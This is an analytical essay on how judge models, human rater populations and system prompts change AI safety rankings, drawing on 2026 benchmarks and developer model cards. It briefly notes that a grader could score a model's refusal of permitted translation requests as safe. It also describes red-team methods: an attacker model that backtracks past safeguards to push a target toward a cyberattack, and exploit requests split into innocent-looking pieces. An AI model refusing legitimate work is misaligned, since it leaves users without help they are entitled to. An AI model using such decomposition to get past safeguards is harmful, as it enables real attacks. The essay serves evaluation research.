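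Most of the sensitivity comes from copyright, where the harmful rate varied by 39.6 points between prompts. In the other six categories it never varied by more than 5.4 points. Copyright makes up a quarter of the requests, so a ranking without it would probably depend much less on the wording. Zhang had no human labels to show which prompt was most accurate, and Sonnet judged its own answers as well as its competitors'.

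In a second experiment, Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models, and the average τ fell to 0.74, which corresponds to about two reversed pairs out of 15. The change of judge may not be the only reason for the drop, since GLM-5, the strictest of the three, also received the wordings that had been strictest when Sonnet used them.

### Rankings that held when the judge changed

The closest match between judges and people comes from *UniSAFE* (Lee, Cho and colleagues, 2026), a study of models that handle both text and images. Three human annotators and three automated judges rated how risky the outputs of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 and Qwen were. The annotators' average, each judge and the judges' average all produced the same safety ranking, with GPT-5 first, Gemini second and Qwen third.

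The judges came from the same three model families as the models they rated, but any preference for their own provider's models was too weak to change the ranking. On one task, editing an image over several turns, the Gemini judge rated Gemini's outputs as slightly riskier than Qwen's (1.71 against 1.69 on a scale from 0 to 3), while the human annotators rated Qwen's as riskier.

Still, three models with wide gaps between them are an easy test. For text questions, the annotators' average risk ratings were 0.63 for GPT-5, 1.69 for Gemini and 1.96 for Qwen. Lee and colleagues used the judges to score 15 models, many of them much closer together. In text-to-image generation, nine had attack success rates between 57% and 67%. The human ratings don't cover those nine, so they can't confirm the order among them.

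In *KSAFE-MM*, Kim, An and colleagues (2026) ranked 12 models on Korean prompts with images. They counted an answer as harmful if either of two judges, GPT-5 nano or Qwen3-235B, flagged it. Three of the models belonged to the same family as one of the judges. When the researchers rescored those three using only the unrelated judge, none moved more than two places. GPT-5 nano kept first place on the general safety prompts even when Qwen3-235B was the only judge.

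Rescoring all 12 models with a single judge had a larger effect on some prompts. On the general prompts, τ between the original ranking and GPT-5 nano's was 0.94, but it was only 0.52 for Qwen's, so about 16 of the 66 pairs of models changed order under Qwen. Kim and colleagues nevertheless call the ranking "highly stable" and conclude that the choice of rule affects only the size of the scores. The most and least vulnerable models did stay the same. On prompts about specifically Korean topics, τ was 0.79 for GPT-5 nano and 0.85 for Qwen, or about seven and five reversed pairs.

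These comparisons probably overstate how well the two judges agree with each other. The original ranking counts every answer that either judge flagged, so each judge's ranking is compared with one that already includes its own flags.

### When the prompts change too

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, paired the prompts from each of five safety benchmarks with the scorers from all five. A scorer consists of a judge model, its instructions and a threshold. They tested 13 open models in all 25 combinations. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that answer.

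The scorers differ widely in what they count as unsafe. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the average unsafe rate was 12% with the strictest definition of harm and 97% with the benchmark's own scorer, which counts almost any answer as unsafe. Changing the scorer usually moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did (median standard deviation of 15.5 points versus 9.9), but this held for only eight of the 13 models, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell treat the result as suggestive.

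The rankings exclude the ForbiddenQuestions scorer because it barely distinguished between models. In the remaining 20 combinations, Gemma-2-9B was always among the three safest models, and two models deliberately modified to remove their refusals were always among the four least safe. The middle of the ranking varied much more. One model adapted for finance moved across nine places, and another finance model and a medical one each moved across six.

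Those moves reflect changes in the prompts as well as the scorers, so they don't measure the effect of the judge alone. Comparing the scorers' rankings within each set of prompts would isolate it.

The benchmarks ranked models similarly on fraud and adult content, but not on privacy, political campaigning or hate. STAR also found the clearest difference between in-group and out-group raters on hate speech. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) reports a similar pattern among automated judges, which agreed much less on safety and cultural sensitivity than on more clear-cut features of an answer, and whose agreement also varied with the language.

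### Correct judges or shared errors

Two judges may agree because both are right or because both make the same mistake. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how often judges make the same mistake on a task unrelated to safety. Nine models from seven families decided whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli compared their verdicts on 1,000 items with the majority verdict of 100 people.

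If φ is the average correlation between two judges' errors, the number of independent votes that k judges are worth is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ).

Nine judges with a φ of 0.391 are equivalent to 9/4.13, or about 2.2, independent votes. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise that number above 1/0.391, or about 2.6. All nine judges gave the same verdict on 319 items and were right on 90.9% of them. Kohli calculates that unanimous verdicts would have been right 99.99% of the time if the judges' errors had been independent.

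An "error" here is a judgment that differs from the human majority's, and a third of the items came from those that people disagreed on most. Some of the shared errors may therefore come from reading ambiguous sentences in a consistent way that differs from how most people read them. A rater population with its own standards would produce the same pattern.

This limits how much a panel of judges can improve a safety ranking, because averaging over judges reduces the interaction between judge and model only to the extent that the judges differ. If those interactions were as strongly correlated as the errors in Kohli's study, even an unlimited panel would keep 39% of a single judge's interaction variance. And if every judge on a panel overlooked misinformation, as the HarmBench classifier often did, they might all rank Llama-3 as safer than Llama-2. Anand's reliability figures can't be used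 to detect such a shared bias, because they were measured against panels of automated judges.

Direct comparisons with people give some support for using automated judges. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), two judges and three people labeled 80 safety examples, and the judges agreed with the people at least as well as the people agreed with one another. For final answers, chance-corrected agreement between judges and people was 0.74. This is good evidence that the judges could replace those three people, but it doesn't show that the judges' errors affect every model equally.

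Judges can also err by being too strict, though in the medical study they were mostly too lenient. *The Culture Within* (2026) used two judges to decide whether answers followed documented cultural norms. When judge and human annotator disagreed, the judge was stricter about 86% of the time, so a standard correction for leniency would have made those labels worse.

Researchers often save effort by reviewing only the answers on which judges disagree, but this misses errors the judges share. In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (2026), a single judge model labeled nearly 2.5 million outputs with each of three versions of a prompt. The researchers automatically accepted the labels for the 75% of outputs on which all three versions agreed, and they acknowledge that this agreement measures consistency, not whether the labels match those of human annotators.

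Afrasyab's clinicians did label answers on which the judges were unanimous. All four judges had approved 31 of the 50 answers in that sample. The stricter clinician rejected eight of these, and the other rejected five. If most of the rejected answers came from one model, the judges' ranking would favor that model no matter how many judges were on the panel.

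## What model cards and audits disclose about their raters

Customers usually see a safety ranking in a model card, the document in which a developer describes a new model and reports its test results. OpenAI and Anthropic call theirs system cards. Most of these rankings are short, with the developer comparing the new model with its predecessors and calling it safer, about as safe or, occasionally, less safe.

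The table below covers four comparisons, each from a different source. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, a single model released in September with two levels of safeguards. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) two days later, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* is dated February 2026. The fourth source is Pluralis, the graded benchmark of local hazards in six Asian countries. "Not stated" means the developer doesn't give the detail where it reports the result.

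| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Pluralis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | Fable 5.1 gives harmful answers more often than Opus 5 | GPT-6 Astra handles difficult requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro's safety scores against another model's | Model B is safer than model A on English prompts for India |
| Judge | Not stated | Not stated | Automated | Judge-Pluralis, a group of language models |
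| Human raters | Not stated | Not stated | None | Three per answer in the sample used to tune the judge |
| Raters' country | Not stated | Not stated | No human raters | India |
| Instructions | Anthropic's usage policy, applied conservatively | OpenAI's safety policies | Left to the Gemini 3 Pro card | Local law and norms |
| Agreement | Not stated | Not stated | Left to the Gemini 3 Pro card | 0.35 to 0.65 |
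| Gap and uncertainty | 94.67% (± 0.73) against 96.34% (± 0.16) harmless | A score for each category | A percentage change | Scores of 0.03 and 0.16 (lower is safer); B's grade runs from "Very Good" to "Poor" depending on the judge |

Pluralis discloses the most about its raters, and its figures look the least reliable. That impression may be unfair, because a developer that published an inter-rater agreement of 0.5 would look worse than a rival that published nothing. Nobody outside the companies can tell whether their graders agree with one another more than Pluralis's raters do.

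Anthropic hires crowdworkers through data-labeling platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", and it describes its standards for their pay and working conditions. It doesn't give their number or countries, or link them to any particular result. It does link results to its own policy experts, a very unusual pool of raters who write the scenarios for long test conversations and read the transcripts afterwards.

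Google DeepMind is the clearest of the three about how its models are judged. Its results come from automated evaluations, "not human evaluation or red teaming", so no panel of people produced them directly. Readers have to open an earlier model's card for the evaluation approach and the safety policies. Fortune reported that an AI governance expert had called the safety information in the six-page card for Gemini 2.5 Pro "meager"; Google said that a fuller technical report would follow. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists 16 Gemini cards published or updated in 2026 alone, including one for Gemini 4 Argon in October, so a reader may have to go through many documents to trace a method.

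OpenAI's comparison has another problem that different graders would not fix, because OpenAI built the test around cases that its existing models were not yet handling well. Suppose two models each fail on a tenth of all requests, independently of each other. On a test made only of requests that the older model failed, the older model would fail every time, if it repeats its mistakes, and the newer one would fail a tenth of the time. The real selection was surely less extreme, and OpenAI says that the error rates don't represent ordinary traffic. But that warning concerns the level of the scores, and the selection also affects the gap between the models. OpenAI does acknowledge this second effect for its jailbreak test, where it expected lower scores from older models because the attackers had designed the prompts to beat them.

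### Results that a log can settle

Some safety results hardly depend on raters. In a test Anthropic calls rewind-attacker, one language model tries to get another to carry out a cyberattack inside a sealed environment. The attacker can call the target model up to 400 times, and when a safeguard blocks it, it can return to an earlier point and try something else. Each task has a concrete goal, such as encrypting a victim's files, and a program checks whether the attacker reached it, which leaves little room for raters to disagree. Over eight runs per model, Fable 5.1 was about as robust as Fable 5.

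Someone still has to judge which results to attribute to the model. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic hired, spent about 74 hours trying to make Fable 5.1 reproduce known software exploits and reported 11 candidate breaks. According to Anthropic's review of the transcripts, one was a defensive fix that its policy permits. In the other ten, the testers had split an attack into innocent-looking requests that the policy also allows. Six of those ten sessions produced no working exploit, and four produced one with the help of a weaker model. Fable 5.1 never produced a complete working exploit alone.

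The same 74 hours yielded eleven breaks, four, or none, depending on the counting rule. Anthropic's rule is reasonable, and the company describes the cases in enough detail for readers to apply a different one. But if a rival's model card counted every candidate break, its model would look worse for the same behavior, even though nobody would dispute which program ran.

Some benchmarks have an answer key, so no rater has to judge the answers. The Bias Benchmark for Question Answering (BBQ), for example, describes a 78-year-old and a 22-year-old at a book club and asks which of them was forgetful. In one version the text doesn't say, so the right answer is "unknown". In the other, the text says that the younger person couldn't remember some names. On questions of the second kind, Anthropic reports 89.9% correct answers for Mythos 5.1 and 84.1% for Mythos 5. Two labs that used the same questions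 and settings should rank the models in nearly the same order.

On BBQ, Mythos 5.1's mistakes lean slightly away from stereotypes. Even when the text makes the right answer clear, the model sometimes says it can't be determined, and it does so slightly more often when the right answer would confirm a stereotype than when it would contradict one. Some people would call this tact, and others would call it another bias. BBQ scores the model against a fixed answer key, but a rater population could accept every answer in the key and still dispute what the score shows about bias.

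### Results that depend on the grader

A grader's verdicts can conflict with a written policy, as OpenAI's hate speech results show. In the results published with GPT-5.5, one model scored 0.868 on hate speech, while two others in the same table scored 0.927 and 0.943. OpenAI attributed the low score to requests to translate text containing disallowed content. Its written policy permits such translations, so OpenAI could call the grader's verdicts errors. Raters who object to a chatbot repeating a slur in any context would have called them correct.

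The explanation covers only the marked score. If the other models had refused the same translations, the grader would have credited them for refusing legitimate work, and their scores would need correcting too.

Anthropic measures political balance, which has no answer key, by giving a model 1,350 pairs of requests that take opposing sides, across 150 topics and nine kinds of task. A Claude model grades whether the two answers in each pair engage with the request in comparable depth and quality. Without a system prompt (the standing instructions that a product adds to every conversation), Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% and Mythos 5 scored 94.9%. If the scores are shares of pairs, the grader marked about 23 pairs as uneven for Mythos 5.1 and 69 for Mythos 5.

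Anthropic attributes the improvement to two kinds of task: humorous stories that argue a political position, and attempts to persuade the user of one. The totals are consistent with one pair for each topic and task, which would make 300 pairs of these two kinds. If the whole gain of 46 pairs came from them, the model improved by about 15 points on those tasks and not at all on others. A human panel might also disagree with the grader most about humor, because two stories can be equally long and polished while conservatives find one of them much crueler than liberals do. A panel would rank Mythos 5 ahead again if it found more than 46 additional uneven pairs from Mythos 5.1 and no additional ones from Mythos 5. That is possible with 150 pairs of humorous stories, but the panel would have to react strongly to Mythos 5.1's stories and not to Mythos 5's.

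An earlier check gives some reason to take the possibility seriously. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) compared six models with this method, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports how GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts. GPT-5 and the original grader differed most over Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed when one answer looked helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked. If Llama 4 gave such answers more often than the other models, switching to GPT-5 would have raised its score the most. That would be a pool-by-model interaction between two automated judges. The check did not compare human raters from different parties, but HUMAINE recruited its participants by party, so such raters are not hard to find.

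Claims about catastrophic risks also involve human judgment. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the results of a biology exercise from their system card. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5. In one scenario about viruses that infect bacteria, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. With so few participants, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 57% to 93%.

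An estimate in working days depends on who makes it. Graders who worked twice as fast as these would halve both models' figures without changing their order. But if different people graded the two models' submissions, a slower group could make its model look more helpful, and therefore more dangerous, than it is. Mowshowitz separately objects that Anthropic has not said what number would have triggered its next risk threshold. Without that number, nobody can work out whether a plausible change of graders would move a model across the threshold.

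### One claim worked through

Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with Opus 5 most deserves a closer look because the company explains why their scores differ. Anthropic reports that, with no system prompt for either model, Fable 5.1's rate of harmless responses was nearly two percentage points lower than Opus 5's. A harmless response is one that doesn't help with the harm requested. The test covers 16 policy areas and seven languages, including Arabic, Hindi and Korean.

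Chance is unlikely to explain the gap of 1.67 points, which has a margin of error of 0.75 points if the published margins are independent 95% intervals. Those margins would fit about 3,600 independent answers from Fable 5.1 and 53,000 from Opus 5, so the test seems to have measured Fable 5.1, the newer model, much less precisely. The published margins cover only the sampling of answers, not the choice of grader.

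Most of the gap comes from questions about illegal drugs, with smaller contributions from disordered eating and targeted violence. In one case, Fable 5.1 refused to name a dose for an injection and then explained how to inject more safely. Anthropic says that many such answers actively discouraged drug use, but that its deliberately conservative grading flagged them for their procedural detail. A nurse at a needle exchange might consider the explanation the safest possible answer, while a police officer might agree with the grader. Their disagreement would mainly affect one model's score, so it could reverse the ranking.

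How much disagreement would it take? The grader flagged 5.33% of Fable 5.1's answers and 3.66% of Opus 5's. Suppose another population flags nothing new but accepts a share *x* of Fable 5.1's flagged answers and a share *y* of Opus 5's. That population ranks Fable 5.1 as safer if

5.33 × (1 − *x*) < 3.66 × (1 − *y*).

If a new group of raters accepts the same share of flagged answers from both models, the order stands, however lenient the group is. If it accepts none of Opus 5's flagged answers, it must accept more than 31% of Fable 5.1's to reverse the order. If it accepts 10% of Opus 5's, it must accept more than 38% of Fable 5.1's. Anthropic attributes more than half of the 1.67-point gap between the models to illegal drugs, so drug questions account for at least 16% of Fable 5.1's flagged answers. The true share could be well above or well below 38%. A breakdown of flagged answers by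 policy area, which Anthropic must have, would narrow down that share without any new ratings.

The ranking changes anyway when the product changes. The table gives harmless response rates for the four models that Anthropic tested in both settings.

| Model | Without a system prompt | On claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% |
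| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% |

Fable 5.1 moves from last place to a virtual tie for first. Two of the six pairs reverse, giving a Kendall's τ of 0.33. As far as anyone can tell from the card, the raters did not cause these changes. A claim that fully specified its rater population but omitted the system prompt would still mislead most users of the chatbot.

Limited to its evidence, the claim might read: "Graders applied our usage policy conservatively to the models' answers to test prompts in seven languages, sent without a system prompt. They flagged 5.3% of Fable 5.1's answers and 3.7% of Opus 5's. Answers about illegal drugs account for most of the difference, and many of them discouraged drug use. With the claude.ai system prompt, Fable 5.1 had the lower rate. We have not tested whether other groups of raters would flag the same answers." The company would have to add who or what the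 graders were.

That is much longer than the original, but nearly all of it is already in the card, spread over a table and a paragraph. The card could also give each of the seven languages its own line. XL-SafetyBench found that model rankings change between countries even under one judge, and Anthropic could publish seven rankings from answers it has already graded. These rankings would show differences between languages rather than between raters.

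### What regulators and outside reviewers ask for

Regulation covers part of this testing. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework sets out how the company meets California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Under the framework, outside evaluators test versions of each model, and the company considers their findings when it assesses systemic risks and decides whether to launch. Anthropic ran most of the evaluations itself.

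The code's chapter on safety and security, published in July 2025, focuses on large-scale dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control over AI, and harmful manipulation. It calls for rigorous evaluations by teams that know the relevant risk and, in most cases, by qualified independent evaluators as well. Expertise is the right requirement for these subjects, because a virologist checking a laboratory protocol needs to be correct, and her nationality shouldn't affect the result.

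Expertise is less decisive when evaluators judge whether an answer demeans a religious minority or gives a worried patient too much confidence. The two clinicians in Afrasyab's medical study were both qualified, yet they differed by 18 points. A rule that evaluators must be qualified would therefore permit two quite different unsafe rates for the same model. For claims of this kind, it is more useful to require the developer to name the evaluators' profession and instructions and report how far they agreed.

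Outside reviewers have begun to examine model cards. The Centre for AI Security and Safety at Simula, a Norwegian research institute, studied Anthropic's card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 alongside four of the company's earlier cards and others from OpenAI and Google. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* assesses whether the reporting is transparent and verifiable, and deliberately does not evaluate the models. Such a review can establish that a developer hasn't identified its graders, but checking the developer's ranking against another population requires the models' answers, with the models' names removed, and a new group of people to judge them.

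### One policy or several populations

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure their models against their own written policies, and there is a good case for this. When two trained raters disagree, they can go back to the text, as OpenAI did with the translation requests. Customers and courts can also read the policy to see what the company has promised. It is hard to see how a developer could breach the average opinion of crowdworkers in seven countries the way it can breach a published rule against helping with fraud. And some answers ought to count as failures whatever a local majority thinks, because a population that saw nothing wrong with abuse of a minority would rank an abusive model as safe.

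Training raters on a policy hides the choice of standard. Someone at Anthropic decided that advice on safer injection should count against a model, and that decision accounts for a good part of Fable 5.1's last place. Raters trained on the policy will reproduce the decision even if they have doubts, as the Cantonese annotator in the institutes' joint test did, so high agreement among them would not be evidence that other people share it.

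Policies that sound fixed can also change. OpenAI warns that its policies, graders and data sets all change over time, and that readers generally shouldn't compare new scores with those in older cards. Anthropic likewise notes that its results for earlier models differ from the ones it first published. Both companies handle this properly by printing scores for older models beside the new ones. But this makes scores consistent only within one card at one date, which is less than advocates of a single policy usually claim.

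A hospital in India or a school in Korea could learn something from results reported by population that it can't learn from a policy score, but such reporting is expensive. RAND, in a report on automated graders, describes the cost of human grading as a common bottleneck, even without this extra demand. Collecting 40 ratings per answer from each of seven populations, for 1,000 answers from each of two models, would require 560,000 ratings, or $140,000 at an assumed 25 cents each. A leading developer could easily pay this for one test, but a system card contains dozens of tests, and expert raters cost far more than 25 cents an answer.

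Reporting results by rater population would also create new ways to mislead. If two models were equally safe and each of seven panels picked one at random, the chance that at least one panel favored the developer's own model would be above 99%. The developer could then advertise that panel's result. Readers might also assume that Indian raters share a single opinion, although cultural zones explain only about 5% of the variation between people. The usual remedy for these problems is for the developer to name the populations and the main comparison before collecting any ratings, then publish every panel's result along with results from a second sample of raters from at least one population.

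A policy score can remain the headline result, with population panels added only where a grader's judgment decides the ranking. For Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, the panels would cover drugs first, then disordered eating and targeted violence. The sample should include answers that the grader passed as well as those it flagged, since another population may object to answers that the policy allows. With 300 answers from each model, three populations, and 40 ratings per answer from each population, this would require 72,000 ratings, about an eighth of the earlier figure.

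What a developer can then claim depends on what it has checked.

| Evidence | A claim it supports |
|---|---|
| A program or an answer key decided each case | "Model A failed fewer of these tasks than model B." |
| One grader applied one policy | "By our policy, as this grader applied it, model A gave fewer harmful answers." |
| Raters from two populations judged the same answers and agreed on the order | "Raters in both India and the United States found model A safer." |
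| The populations disagreed on the order | "Raters in India found model A safer; raters in the United States found model B safer." |
| The gap is smaller than the uncertainty | "This test does not separate the two models." |

Developers could use the last row more often. In its table of harmful requests, Anthropic bolds the highest rate. On claude.ai, that is Fable 5's, which is a hundredth of a point above Fable 5.1's, although the margins of error are seven or eight times as large as that gap. Anthropic is more careful about long conversations on suicide and self-harm. Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% of cases and Mythos 5 in 54%, each give or take 14 points, and Anthropic calls their overall performance comparable.
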